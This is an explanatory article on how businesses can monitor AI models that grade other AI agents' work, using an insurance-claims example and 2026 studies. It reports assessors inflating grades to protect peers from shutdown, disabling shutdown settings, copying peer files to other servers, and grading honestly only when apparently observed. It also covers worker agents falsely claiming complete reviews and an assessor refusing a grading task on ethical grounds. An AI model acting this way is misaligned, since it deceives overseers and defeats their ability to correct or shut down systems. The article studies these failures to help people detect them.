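# Monitoring AI Models That Assess Work in Automated Business Workflows

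## What is a misaligned assessment in an automated workflow?

An assessment is misaligned when one AI model, judging another's work, departs systematically from the standard the business set. Its errors tend in one direction or are concentrated in one kind of case. For example, the assessing model may keep passing long, confident reports, or keep failing work that another system had already marked as doubtful. The term applies whatever the cause and whether or not the model intends the errors. The problem has become a practical one because businesses have begun adopting workflows in which one AI agent supervises and assesses another, as Kahn (2026) describes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*.

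### Workers, assessors and workflows

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes text as input and produces text in reply. Given the wording of an insurance policy and a description of a loss, it can write a paragraph on whether the policy covers the loss. By itself, it cannot open the customer's file or send money. An agent is a language model with access to tools that let it take such actions. It runs in a loop. The model writes an action, then ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next step.

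A workflow sets the order in which models and ordinary software do their parts. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares it to an assembly line, where the people at each station make their own decisions but someone designed the flow in advance. The insurer Allianz uses such a workflow in Australia to handle claims for food that spoils in a power cut. In the example in Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, a customer claims AUD 250 after a storm, and seven agents process the claim. One checks that the policy covers the loss, another checks that the storm took place, another looks for signs of fraud, and another works out the payment. At the end, an audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary for a human, who decides on the payment. Some insurance processes have no human step for simple cases. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For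 Trust* reports that 49.7% of German pet-insurance claims went through fully automatically in 2025.

The model or agent that does the task is the worker. The model that grades, approves or flags the worker's output is the assessor, which papers variously call a judge, a critic or an evaluator. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic arrangement as

ŷ = J(x, C)

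where x is the thing under assessment, C is whatever else the assessor receives (a scoring guide, reference documents, part of the record of the run), and ŷ is the verdict. The formula has a practical consequence. If a claim file states that the agent checked the policy's expiry date, and the policy database is not part of x or C, the assessor has no means of finding out whether the date is right. Some newer assessors are themselves agents and can go and look, but the plain version judges only the packet that it receives.

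### What software does with a verdict

A program cannot easily act on a written opinion, so designers often make the assessor choose its answer from a fixed list. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, a 2026 benchmark of enterprise workflows, the approval agent must return one of six decisions: approve, reject, require prior approval, require documents, out of scope, or error. Each decision can then trigger a different branch of ordinary code.

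The simplest branch releases the work, so the payment goes out or the email reaches the customer. Another sends the work back for a retry. Anthropic describes a loop in which one agent produces a draft, a second evaluates it against set criteria, and the first revises it, until the draft reaches a quality threshold or the loop hits a maximum number of rounds. Without that maximum, an assessor that keeps finding small faults can keep the loop running at the business's expense. A third branch escalates the case to a person. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes a system in which a critic agent searches each draft decision for errors and unsupported assumptions, the drafting agent revises once, and a human underwriter makes every binding decision.

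A business can also use verdicts to decide what happens to the worker. It averages them over weeks and retrains, replaces or shuts down the worker if the average falls below some threshold. Researchers have reported that when verdicts have consequences for the model being assessed, the assessor sometimes inflates scores or takes other steps that keep that model running, which is called peer preservation.

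All of this assumes that the software reads the verdict, which it sometimes does not. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a food-ordering agent in commercial use, whose built-in assessor could write a free-text note about a suspected bug. Over 220 test conversations, the assessor wrote 125 such notes, often correctly identifying the fault, but no later step used them. The gate that decided whether a conversation had passed failed none of the 220, because its designers had connected it only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks.

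### An illustrative claims workflow

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A worker decides whether to pay or refuse 10,000 insurance claims a month, and gets 500 of them wrong. An assessor then reads each decision together with the claim file. If it flags the decision, a claims handler looks at it. If it passes the decision, software carries it out and no person sees it.

A bad case here is one in which the worker made the wrong decision, whether it approved or refused the claim. A claim that it rightly refused is a good case.

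| | Bad cases (worker decided wrongly) | Good cases (worker decided rightly) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor flags | 300 | 95 | 395 |
| Assessor passes | 200 | 9,405 | 9,605 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The catch rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of bad cases that the assessor flags. From the first column, it is 300 / 500 = 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that the assessor flags. From the second column, it is 95 / 9,500 = 1%. Specificity, the usual term in medicine, is one minus the false-alarm rate, or 99%. The 200 bad cases in the second row are the missed cases.

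The rows show how often the assessor's flags and passes are correct. Of the 395 flags, 300 are right, or about 76%, so the claims handlers who review them will find the assessor fairly useful. Of the 9,605 passed decisions, 200 are wrong, or about 2.1%.

Overall accuracy is more misleading than informative. The assessor gives the right verdict on 300 + 9,405 = 9,705 of the 10,000 cases, or about 97%. But an assessor that passed everything without reading it would score 95%, because 95% of the decisions are good. A vendor who quotes 97% accuracy therefore tells the insurer almost nothing about how well the assessor finds the 500 bad decisions, which is what the insurer bought it to do.

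### Four causes of a wrong verdict

Some errors are random. The same assessor can return different verdicts on the same input, even with settings that are supposed to prevent this. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four models ten times each over standard sets of questions, with the model version fixed and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in the output) at zero. The models compared pairs of answers, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts flipped between runs, depending on the model and the test. For the study's main model, the noise largely averaged out, and the same candidates came top in all ten runs. For two noisier models, the top places changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Averaging helps an insurer less than it helps someone publishing rankings, because the insurer pays or refuses each claim, and a needless review of one customer's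 file does not recover a wrong payment to another. Random error has no direction, so on its own it does not meet the definition of a misaligned assessment.

An assessor has a consistent bias when its verdicts respond to something that the business's standard treats as irrelevant. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that even a fairly strong assessor, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the experimenters swapped the order of the two answers. The bias need not favour the worker. In a case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an assessor with access to the actual database checked whether a worker had moved its contents correctly, and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. It still failed the work, with a score of 0.70, when its input included a false note from an earlier "expert" screening. Without the note, it gave a score of 0.99. Running a biased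 assessor again does not remove the bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) makes the same distinction: repeated trials reduce the random part of the error, which correcting for bias leaves unchanged. Because an assessor can repeatedly give the same wrong score, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures an assessor's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with human raters.

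The assessor may also apply the standard correctly to a false record. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. The test was lenient, since a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened. Even so, the agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. About half of the incomplete runs explicitly claimed full coverage, and about another quarter did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything. An assessor that saw only the reports would have had little reason to object.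 Both this study and *MCAIR* (2026), which looks at false reports of task completion, define the failure as a mismatch between the report and the record of the run, whether or not the worker meant to deceive. A business can check for that mismatch, but it has no reliable way to check a motive.

Finally, an assessor may change its verdict because of what the verdict will lead to. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had models label responses as safe or unsafe, and changed only a short added notice about what the scores would mean for the model under assessment. In the most affected group of responses, the share labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. The average shifts for each model and condition on the two safety test sets were smaller, between about 2 and 3.5 percentage points, and the study covered only three open-weight models. The worker's output was the same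 in every condition, so inspecting it alone could not have explained the difference.

### One wrong verdict and two hundred

Suppose the worker approves a claim for AUD 250 of spoiled food on a policy that had lapsed a week earlier, and the assessor passes the approval. The log contains the claim, the approval and the word "pass". The assessor may have flagged the approval on another run. Or something may have swayed it, such as a confident explanation from the worker, the worker's false report of a policy check, or a sentence in the assessor's instructions saying that workers with low scores face replacement. The log entry is the same in all four cases. An experiment on this one claim also reveals little about the cause. If an engineer deletes the sentence about replacement and the verdict changes to "flag", the sentence may have caused the pass, or the verdict may have changed by chance.

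The simplest way to distinguish random errors from errors caused by a fixed response to the input is to run the assessor again over many claims. If the illustrative insurer's assessor made purely random errors, each run would have an independent 60% chance of flagging each bad claim and a 1% chance of flagging each good one. A second pass over the 9,605 passed claims would then flag about 120 of the 200 missed cases, along with about 94 good claims. If every error came from a fixed response to the input, the second pass would flag nothing new. A real assessor will fall somewhere between these extremes. Even a small share of changed verdicts can matter, since the 214 new flags in the random case are only 2.2% of the passed claims but include most of the bad claims the first run missed.

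Repetition does not separate the other three causes, because each of them can produce the same wrong verdict every time. For those, someone has to change or check one thing across a large set of claims:

- For a suspected bias, change the irrelevant feature (the order of the documents, the length of the explanation, a note from an earlier stage) and count how many verdicts move, and in which direction.
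- For a misleading report, compare what the worker reported with the tool calls and results in the trace, the stored record of the run.
- For a verdict shaded by its consequences, keep the claims identical and remove the information about consequences.

Random flips in verdicts go both ways, so they partly cancel in a large enough set. If the verdicts still lean one way, that points to the thing that changed. The remedies also differ. If an insurer's worker submits false reports, and the insurer buys a stronger assessor but gives it the same reports, it has spent money on the assessor when the problem was the reports.

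### Why flagged cases cannot reveal missed ones

Businesses have people review what the assessor flags. At the illustrative insurer, claims handlers open all 395 flagged decisions and find 300 bad and 95 good, so about three in four flags are right. They can't calculate the catch rate from this review, because it also depends on how many bad decisions the assessor didn't flag.

The same flagged pile could come with very different catch rates. If the 9,605 passed decisions contained no bad ones, the catch rate would be 300 / 300 = 100%. With 200 bad ones, it is 300 / 500 = 60%. With 1,200, it would be 300 / 1,500 = 20%. The handlers would see the same 395 files and write the same monthly report in all three cases. More handlers, or more careful ones, would not help, because the missing information is in the passed decisions.

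Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which gives the definitive answer, only for men whose PSA level is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information on how many men below the threshold have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positive results makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. The claims example is an extreme case because people checked only decisions that the assessor had flagged. Of those 395 decisions, 300 were bad and 95 were good, so the assessor's catch rate and false-alarm rate both appear to be 100%, whatever the true rates were.

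Some missed cases surface in other ways. A customer whose claim the worker wrongly refused may well complain, but one who received money in error probably will not, so complaints over-represent wrongful refusals among the 200.

An assessor that flags nothing is the hardest case to interpret, because the lack of flags looks like good news. In one batch of 100 test conversations with the ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied, the gate flagged none, but human review of the same batch confirmed 23 distinct defects. That count relies mainly on one analyst, and the test conversations contained more difficult situations than usual, so the number may not apply to ordinary customers. Whatever the exact count, zero flags leave no figure to scale up or correct, so the true number of defects could be almost anything. Only reviewing passed cases can narrow it down. At the illustrative insurer,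 a reviewer who checked passed decisions at random would find about one bad decision in every 48.

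## Which biases distort a model's assessments in ordinary use?

If the illustrative insurer's assessor favours long explanations, many of the 200 bad decisions it missed will be ones that the worker explained at length. An insurer that knows about this bias can check decisions with long explanations first. Researchers have measured how far verdicts shift with the actual author of an answer, the author named in the prompt, the order and length of the answers, their formatting, and the opinions of other agents. In much of this research, the assessor chooses between two answers, whereas the insurer's assessor judges one decision at a time, so the results do not directly show how many bad decisions it would miss.

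### Self-preference and real quality

A business that has licensed one model may well use it as both worker and assessor. The assessor might then show self-preference, which means judging its own output more favourably than equally good output from another model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two mechanisms that earlier researchers proposed. An assessor may recognise its own writing, or it may favour text that it finds easy to predict, as its own text tends to be.

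A model's high score for its own work doesn't prove favouritism, because the work may really be better. Suppose the insurer's worker and assessor are the same model, and the insurer tries out a rival worker that gets 1,000 of 10,000 claims wrong instead of 500. For both workers, the assessor catches 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones, as before. It passes 9,605 of its own model's decisions, or about 96%, and 9,310 of the rival's, or about 93%. The three-point gap comes entirely from the rival's extra mistakes. If the insurer compares only the wrong decisions, the gap disappears, since the assessor passes 40% of them for both workers.

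A test for self-preference therefore has to hold quality constant. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this without paying people to grade every answer. Twenty models each answered the same 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers to the same request as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, twice, with the order reversed the second time. The measure is

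β = PIR − Null-PIR

where PIR is the share of these pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times. Null-PIR is the share of comparisons between two outside answers, also equally good, in which the model chose a designated one of the two both times. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, β is 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307, the highest of the twenty. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so that model tended to choose other models' answers over its own.

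Of the twenty models, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers by a statistically significant margin, while three showed no clear bias. Judging quality accurately did not prevent bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, for example, chose the better answer 87 times in a separate test on 100 pairs with a large difference in quality. Seven models chose the better answer fewer than 80 times in that test, which makes their β values hard to interpret.

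The measure has two weaknesses. First, the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the difference that Yang and colleagues allowed between "equal" answers. Three human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time on deliberately close cases. Second, the subtraction doesn't cancel a model's general preferences, such as a preference for bulleted lists, as the researchers intended. The baseline, as they define it, includes each pair of outside answers twice, with each answer in turn as the designated one, so a preference for lists raises one count, lowers the other and leaves the baseline unchanged. A model that both prefers lists and writes them would therefore still get a high β, whether or not it recognised its own work. The subtraction does correct for how often a model keeps its choice when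 the order of the answers changes.

### When the assessor cannot tell that an answer is wrong

A model's lack of knowledge can also look like self-preference. If a model cannot solve a maths problem and writes a wrong answer, it may fail to see the mistake when it assesses that answer. It might have passed a wrong answer from anyone else too.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for measuring self-preference. They took questions on which the assessor's own answer was worse than a reference answer and recorded the probability that the assessor voted for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and recorded the probability that the assessor voted for the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

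On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 32.9%, which earlier methods would have reported as bias. It gave other models' wrong answers slightly more, so its corrected self-preference was −4.7 percentage points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0%. Its self-preference was still 19.3 percentage points after the correction, though it had only 50 wrong answers to test. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. About half of the individual experiments still showed a statistically significant effect, and larger models tended to retain more of their self-preference after the correction.

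The control matches answers only by whether they lost to the reference, so one wrong answer may still be more plausible than the other. For open-ended tasks such as translation, other models judged which answer was worse. The assessors were mostly from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and GPT-4 generations, which are well behind the models businesses can buy now.

The insurer could run the same control on its own claims. Suppose it gives the assessor another model's wrong decisions on the 500 claims its worker got wrong, and the assessor passes 180 of them, compared with 200 when the decisions came from its own model. Authorship would then account for 20 missed cases. The other 180 would be claims that this assessor cannot judge, whichever model decides them. Hiding the author's identity would catch at most 20 more errors, so the insurer would gain more from giving the assessor better information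 or using a different assessor.

### Labels that name the author

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the test. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements, such as an event or a character, from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, were much newer than those in most studies of this kind, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones.

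When the prompt did not mention an author, seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other assessor also rated Kimi's selections among the best. In an analysis that corrected for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each assessor, and excluded two assessors that gave almost everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. In a second analysis, which included all ten models, the effect varied considerably between assessors.

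In a second experiment, the prompt described each selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The experiment collected 4,800 ratings, using pairs of selections that the assessor had previously scored about equally. The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. The selection's true source changed the score by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

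All ten models rated selections higher when they were labelled as the model's own than when they were labelled as another model's. Compared with no label, six models raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "another" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, by 0.28 points for its "own" work, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them, by 0.34 points for "another" model's. The practical effect depends on the passing score the business sets. If the insurer passes every decision that scores at least 5 out of 7, a shift of 0.43 points changes verdicts only for decisions near 5.

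Choosing story elements is far from ordinary business work, so Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points, or about 2% of the scale's range, compared with about 7% in the story experiment. But it lowered feasibility scores by 0.12 points, so a business can't correct for labels by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

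Workflows often label work as the model's own without anyone intending it. When a designer has a model draft a letter and then asks it to "review your draft", the word "your" is the label. Like the notice about consequences in *Context Over Content*, the label doesn't change the work being assessed, and a designer can leave it out. Chae and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether hiding the author reliably removes the bias in other kinds of work.

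### Order, length and formatting

An assessor that compares two answers may favour one because of the order in which it reads them. Length and formatting can also bias its assessment, but unlike order, they often go together with quality. A thorough answer tends to be longer than a careless one, so an assessor can treat length as a sign of thoroughness even when the extra text adds nothing.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured all three effects with pairs of answers that deserved a tie. For order, the two answers were identical. For length, one answer was on average about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts. For formatting, the content was the same, but one version used Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists, and the other was plain prose. The score is the share of pairs in which the assessor preferred the version with the feature, minus the share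 in which it preferred the other, so zero means no overall preference.

| Assessor | Preference for formatted text | Preference for longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting had the largest effect overall. Some preference for it might be reasonable, since headings and lists can make a text easier to read. To check, Soumik asked two people to choose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five assessors preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The check was small, but the gap is wide.

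Three of the five assessors favoured padded answers over shorter ones, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the short answer was the long one cut to about 40% of its length, so the long answer was more complete. Each assessor chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Telling assessors to prefer short answers would therefore be a poor remedy, because they might then penalise answers that are long for a good reason.

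When the two answers were identical, the preference for one position was at most 0.04. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found an order effect in MiniMax-M2.7, but the two tests measure different things. An assessor can easily call identical answers a tie, but it has to weigh different answers of similar quality against each other, and their order can then affect the verdict. Soumik ran Claude Sonnet 4 on ordinary pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two runs disagreed. Ties made up 32.8% of the verdicts. Some of those may be real ties, but the figure suggests that order affected many verdicts without favouring one position overall.

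Smaller models' choices can depend almost entirely on the order of the answers. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B chose the designated outside answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time. That is close to the 0% expected from a model that ignored the content and always picked the same position, and far below the 25% expected from coin flips.

An assessor that judges one claim at a time has no second answer to compare, so this kind of order effect can't arise, although the order of the documents in the file might still matter. Length and formatting could still bias the assessor, because the worker writes an explanation for every decision. Soumik tested these biases only on pairs of answers, and with models from 2024 and 2025, so an insurer would have to test its current assessor on its own claims.

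### What the other agents said

In a chain of agents, the assessor often receives the earlier agents' notes together with the final decision. The false "expert" note in *Grounded but Not Immune* turned a pass into a fail, but one case cannot show how assessors respond in general. The general effect is hard to measure because a discussion between agents can change the final answer as well as the assessor's verdict on it. If other agents persuade a worker to give a wrong answer and its score drops, the assessor may have judged correctly.

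Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated the two effects in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. They took 500 questions from each of three standard tests. A model answered each question, read statements attributed to six invented, named people, and answered again. The researchers had written the statements so that all six, three or none were correct. Assessors then scored the second answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, once without the statements and once with them. Because the answer was the same both times, a consistent difference in scores had to come from the assessor's response to the statements.

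The discussion changed the answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a separate model estimated how strongly each answer supported a particular wrong claim. The average estimate was 14.2% when the worker answered again without reading any statements, 32.6% after it read six wrong statements, and 9.0% after it read six correct ones. After wrong statements, the average was 39.7% when one of the six people had a title such as "team leader", compared with 25.5% when nobody had a title.

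The assessors reacted in opposite directions to the statements they read before scoring. Guerra and colleagues estimated a number for each assessor, which is positive if the assessor scored the same answer higher after reading correct statements and lower after reading wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, the number was +0.64 for Mistral-7B, close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B, and negative for Gemma-2-9B (−0.33), Llama-3.1-8B (−0.24), GPT-5.4-mini (−0.17) and GPT-4o (−0.10). These numbers are on the internal scale of a statistical model, not the five-point scale, and the sizes for the two OpenAI models are not directly comparable with the rest. The main result is the signs, which did not depend on self-preference, since they stayed the same when the researchers removed every case in which an assessor scored an answer from its own model family.

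Suppose the insurer's coverage and fraud agents both report that a lapsed policy is still active, and the worker approves the claim. An assessor with a negative number would tend to score that approval higher after reading the two notes than without them. It would be most lenient when the earlier agents had all made the same mistake, which is when the insurer most needs it to object. An assessor with a positive number would tend to become stricter. If the insurer averaged the two numbers, the effects would partly cancel, and the average would not show that both assessors had responded to the notes.

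The study does not establish why the assessors differ. Its statistical model does not account for whether the answer under assessment agreed with the statements, so a negative number does not show that the assessor was following the majority. The four open-weight assessors, which also wrote the answers, are small and date from 2023 and 2024. The only recent assessor, GPT-5.4-mini, scored answers from just one of the three tests. A business cannot infer from this study whether a larger current model would respond in the same direction, or at all.

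Even without the statements, the four open-weight assessors agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their scores were also unreliable, partly because they lacked the answer key. Adding the key to the prompt raised the share of correct answers that they scored 4 or 5 from 73.3% to 97.5%, and widened the average gap between the scores of right and wrong answers from 1.59 to 3.30 points.

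### Which remedies worked

Soumik also compared nine ways of changing the prompt or combining several runs. Position swapping runs the assessor with the answers in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. Another method has the assessor reason step by step before giving a verdict. A combined version adds a five-part scoring guide to the step-by-step reasoning and runs the prompt in both orders, which takes two calls instead of one.

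Soumik tested these on 400 ordinary pairs with recorded human preferences and about 200 misleading pairs, in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. The table shows the change in agreement with the human or known-correct verdicts, in percentage points, compared with a plain prompt.

| Assessor | Ordinary pairs, reasoning first | Ordinary pairs, combined | Misleading pairs, reasoning first | Misleading pairs, combined |
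|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +7.2 | +11.5 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.0 | +7.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +1.0 | +4.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +0.4 | +0.7 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |

The combined remedy did best on ordinary pairs, where it brought Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, to 71.0% agreement, the highest figure in the comparison. On misleading pairs, it made three of the five assessors worse, and position swapping alone lowered agreement for all five, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Swapping turns some correct verdicts into ties, and a tie is always wrong when one answer is clearly better. Reasoning first is safer because it did not lower agreement for any assessor on either set, although only the gains for Claude Sonnet 4 were large enough to rule out chance.

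A remedy could improve a model's agreement with people without reducing its bias. Under the combined remedy, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with people much more often, but its preference for formatted text rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning before judging reduced that preference to 0.49, and reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but both models still strongly preferred formatted text. No remedy reduced the preference for length in every model. Soumik recommends removing differences in formatting before the assessor reads the answers. Ordinary software could do this by putting every worker's explanation into the same plain template, but the comparison did not test this approach.

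Step-by-step reasoning is a less dependable remedy for self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that it helped in some cases but increased the bias in Qwen models, and Yang and colleagues also found slight increases in some of their tests. Yang and colleagues had more success with a prompt that told the assessor to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority of those choices deciding the result. This reduced the bias in all four of the high self-preference models they tested, by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three must have been less than a fifth.

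None of these prompts deals with the notes of other agents. Guerra and colleagues plan to test whether an instruction to ignore such notes works. A designer could withhold the notes, but some contain facts the assessor needs, such as whether a storm took place. Guerra and colleagues suggest having the assessor first score the work without the notes, then report whether the notes change its verdict. For the illustrative insurer, that would mean up to 10,000 extra assessments a month. It would produce a list of claims on which the notes may have changed the verdict, though some verdicts would also change by chance.

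## Do AI assessors go easier when a bad verdict has consequences?

Some do, at least in experiments. In studies published in 2026, several assessors gave the same work more favourable verdicts when their instructions or files indicated that the verdict would decide another model's future. Unlike the biases in the previous section, this one depends on what the assessor is told about the consequences, not on the work or other agents' opinions of it.

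### Grading a model that faces shutdown

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz first documented peer preservation in spring 2026. Kahn reports that they set their scenarios in a fictional AI company called OpenBrain and gave a model a task that, if done faithfully, would lead to another model, the "peer", being shut down. They did not instruct the model to prevent the shutdown. It learned about the peer from documents it read while working.

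Two of the scenarios resemble assessment in a business. In one, the assessor summarises a year of financial data for the peer and gives a grade from A to C under the company's guidelines. The data show steady losses, so the correct grade is C, which triggers the shutdown. In the other, the assessor scores 20 of the peer's outputs against a benchmark, and the company retires the peer if the result falls below a threshold. The researchers used three sets of outputs, all designed to fail: factual answers, word associations, and text that the scenario treats as harmful, with harmless content about the colour red as a stand-in.

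Because the researchers knew the correct result, they could recognise an inflated one. They had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, extract the final scores from the transcripts. Assessors also make ordinary mistakes, so the study's rates of grade inflation are increases over a baseline.

The researchers also varied the assessor's working relationship with the peer, using a record of past collaboration that gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The assessor found this record in a company file, found it there and also read about it in its instructions, or retrieved it from a memory summary before starting.

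The version of *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML reports that all eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, protected their peers in some way. The behaviour appeared even with uncooperative peers and was stronger with cooperative ones. Some models graded accurately when they appeared to be under human observation and inflated the scores when they did not. Models also disabled shutdown settings or copied the peer's files to another server. The 99.7% figure that Kahn quotes for Gemini 3 Flash is for disabling a shutdown setting, not inflating scores.

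Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly, calling the shutdown "unethical" and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. A business would notice a refusal more easily than an inflated score, as long as its software doesn't treat a missing verdict as a pass. A separate experiment by Rundong Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found three profiles among four models: overriding the shutdown decision, refusing on principle, and complying fully. A business therefore can't assume its own assessor behaves like the most protective model in either study.

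To apply these results to the illustrative insurer, suppose it replaces any worker that receives more than 600 flags a month. The rival worker from the previous section, which gets 1,000 claims wrong, would receive 690 flags, of which 600 are correct and 90 are false. The assessor would have to withhold 90 flags to keep that worker from being replaced. An assessor that grades 20 outputs together and has the pass mark can work out how far to raise the scores. An assessor that reads one claim at a time, with no running total, cannot aim for a threshold in this way, although it could still become more lenient on every claim.

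### Repeating the study

A second group of researchers repeated the study's core experiments with five of the original models: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. They tested only behaviours for which the original study had found statistically significant effects. In most scenarios the results pointed in the same direction as before, and models again tended to protect cooperative peers more. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

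The group reports its sample size inconsistently. Its method description gives 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer, and its discussion also gives 50. But a table in its appendix lists 100 runs for the replication and 50 for the original study, possibly because the columns are swapped. The group claims to have confirmed only the direction of the effect, not its size, which is reasonable with either number.

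The study also tested whether the protection extends to people. The researchers kept the relationship history the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score. Across four models, there was no significant difference between the human employee and the AI peer. To check that the models had noticed the change, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini classify the subject of each assessor's report as a person or an AI system. It identified a person in at least 99.8% of reports from the human version.

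A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a fairly large one. If an assessor inflates grades in about half of its runs, a comparison between two groups of 50 runs has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, or about 14 points with 100 runs in each group. Still, the result is relevant to businesses that use models to grade people's work, such as the files that claims handlers complete, because an employer could not assume that the leniency applies only to software.

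The replication also compared five sizes of one model family, Qwen3.5, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smaller models generally showed more peer preservation across the grading and other scenarios, though the decline with size was uneven. The smallest model initially read its memory of the peer in only about 46% of runs, and adding a one-sentence reminder raised that share to 99%. The evidence so far comes from a single family, but if the pattern holds in others, a business that chooses a small assessor to save money may be choosing one that is more protective of its peers.

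Raising reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes to itself before acting, increased peer preservation in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, and had no consistent effect in Kimi K3. A business therefore can't expect more reasoning to reduce the behaviour in every model. These results come from scenarios in which the model could copy the peer's files, so they don't show how the setting affects grades.

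### The same model name, different behaviour

The discrepancy was large for Gemini 3 Flash. The original team told the second group that they had rerun the model after publication, using their own software and the same settings, and got different results from those they had published. Google provides the model only as an online service, so neither team could inspect it. The second group suspects that Google had changed something behind the service.

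That remains a suspicion. The second group also accessed the models through a different intermediary service and noted that the amount of reasoning can vary between runs. Those factors could explain why the two groups disagree, but the intermediary cannot explain why the first group could not reproduce its own numbers. Chance might explain part of it, since samples of this size can differ by several points without any change in the model. The size of the difference between the first group's two runs is not public.

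The illustrative insurer's measurements risk going out of date without any visible change. Its 60% catch rate and 1% false-alarm rate describe the assessor in the month the insurer measured them. If the provider later modifies the model but keeps its name, the same prompt and claims could produce 250 correct flags a month instead of 300, while the insurer's log would still show the same model name.

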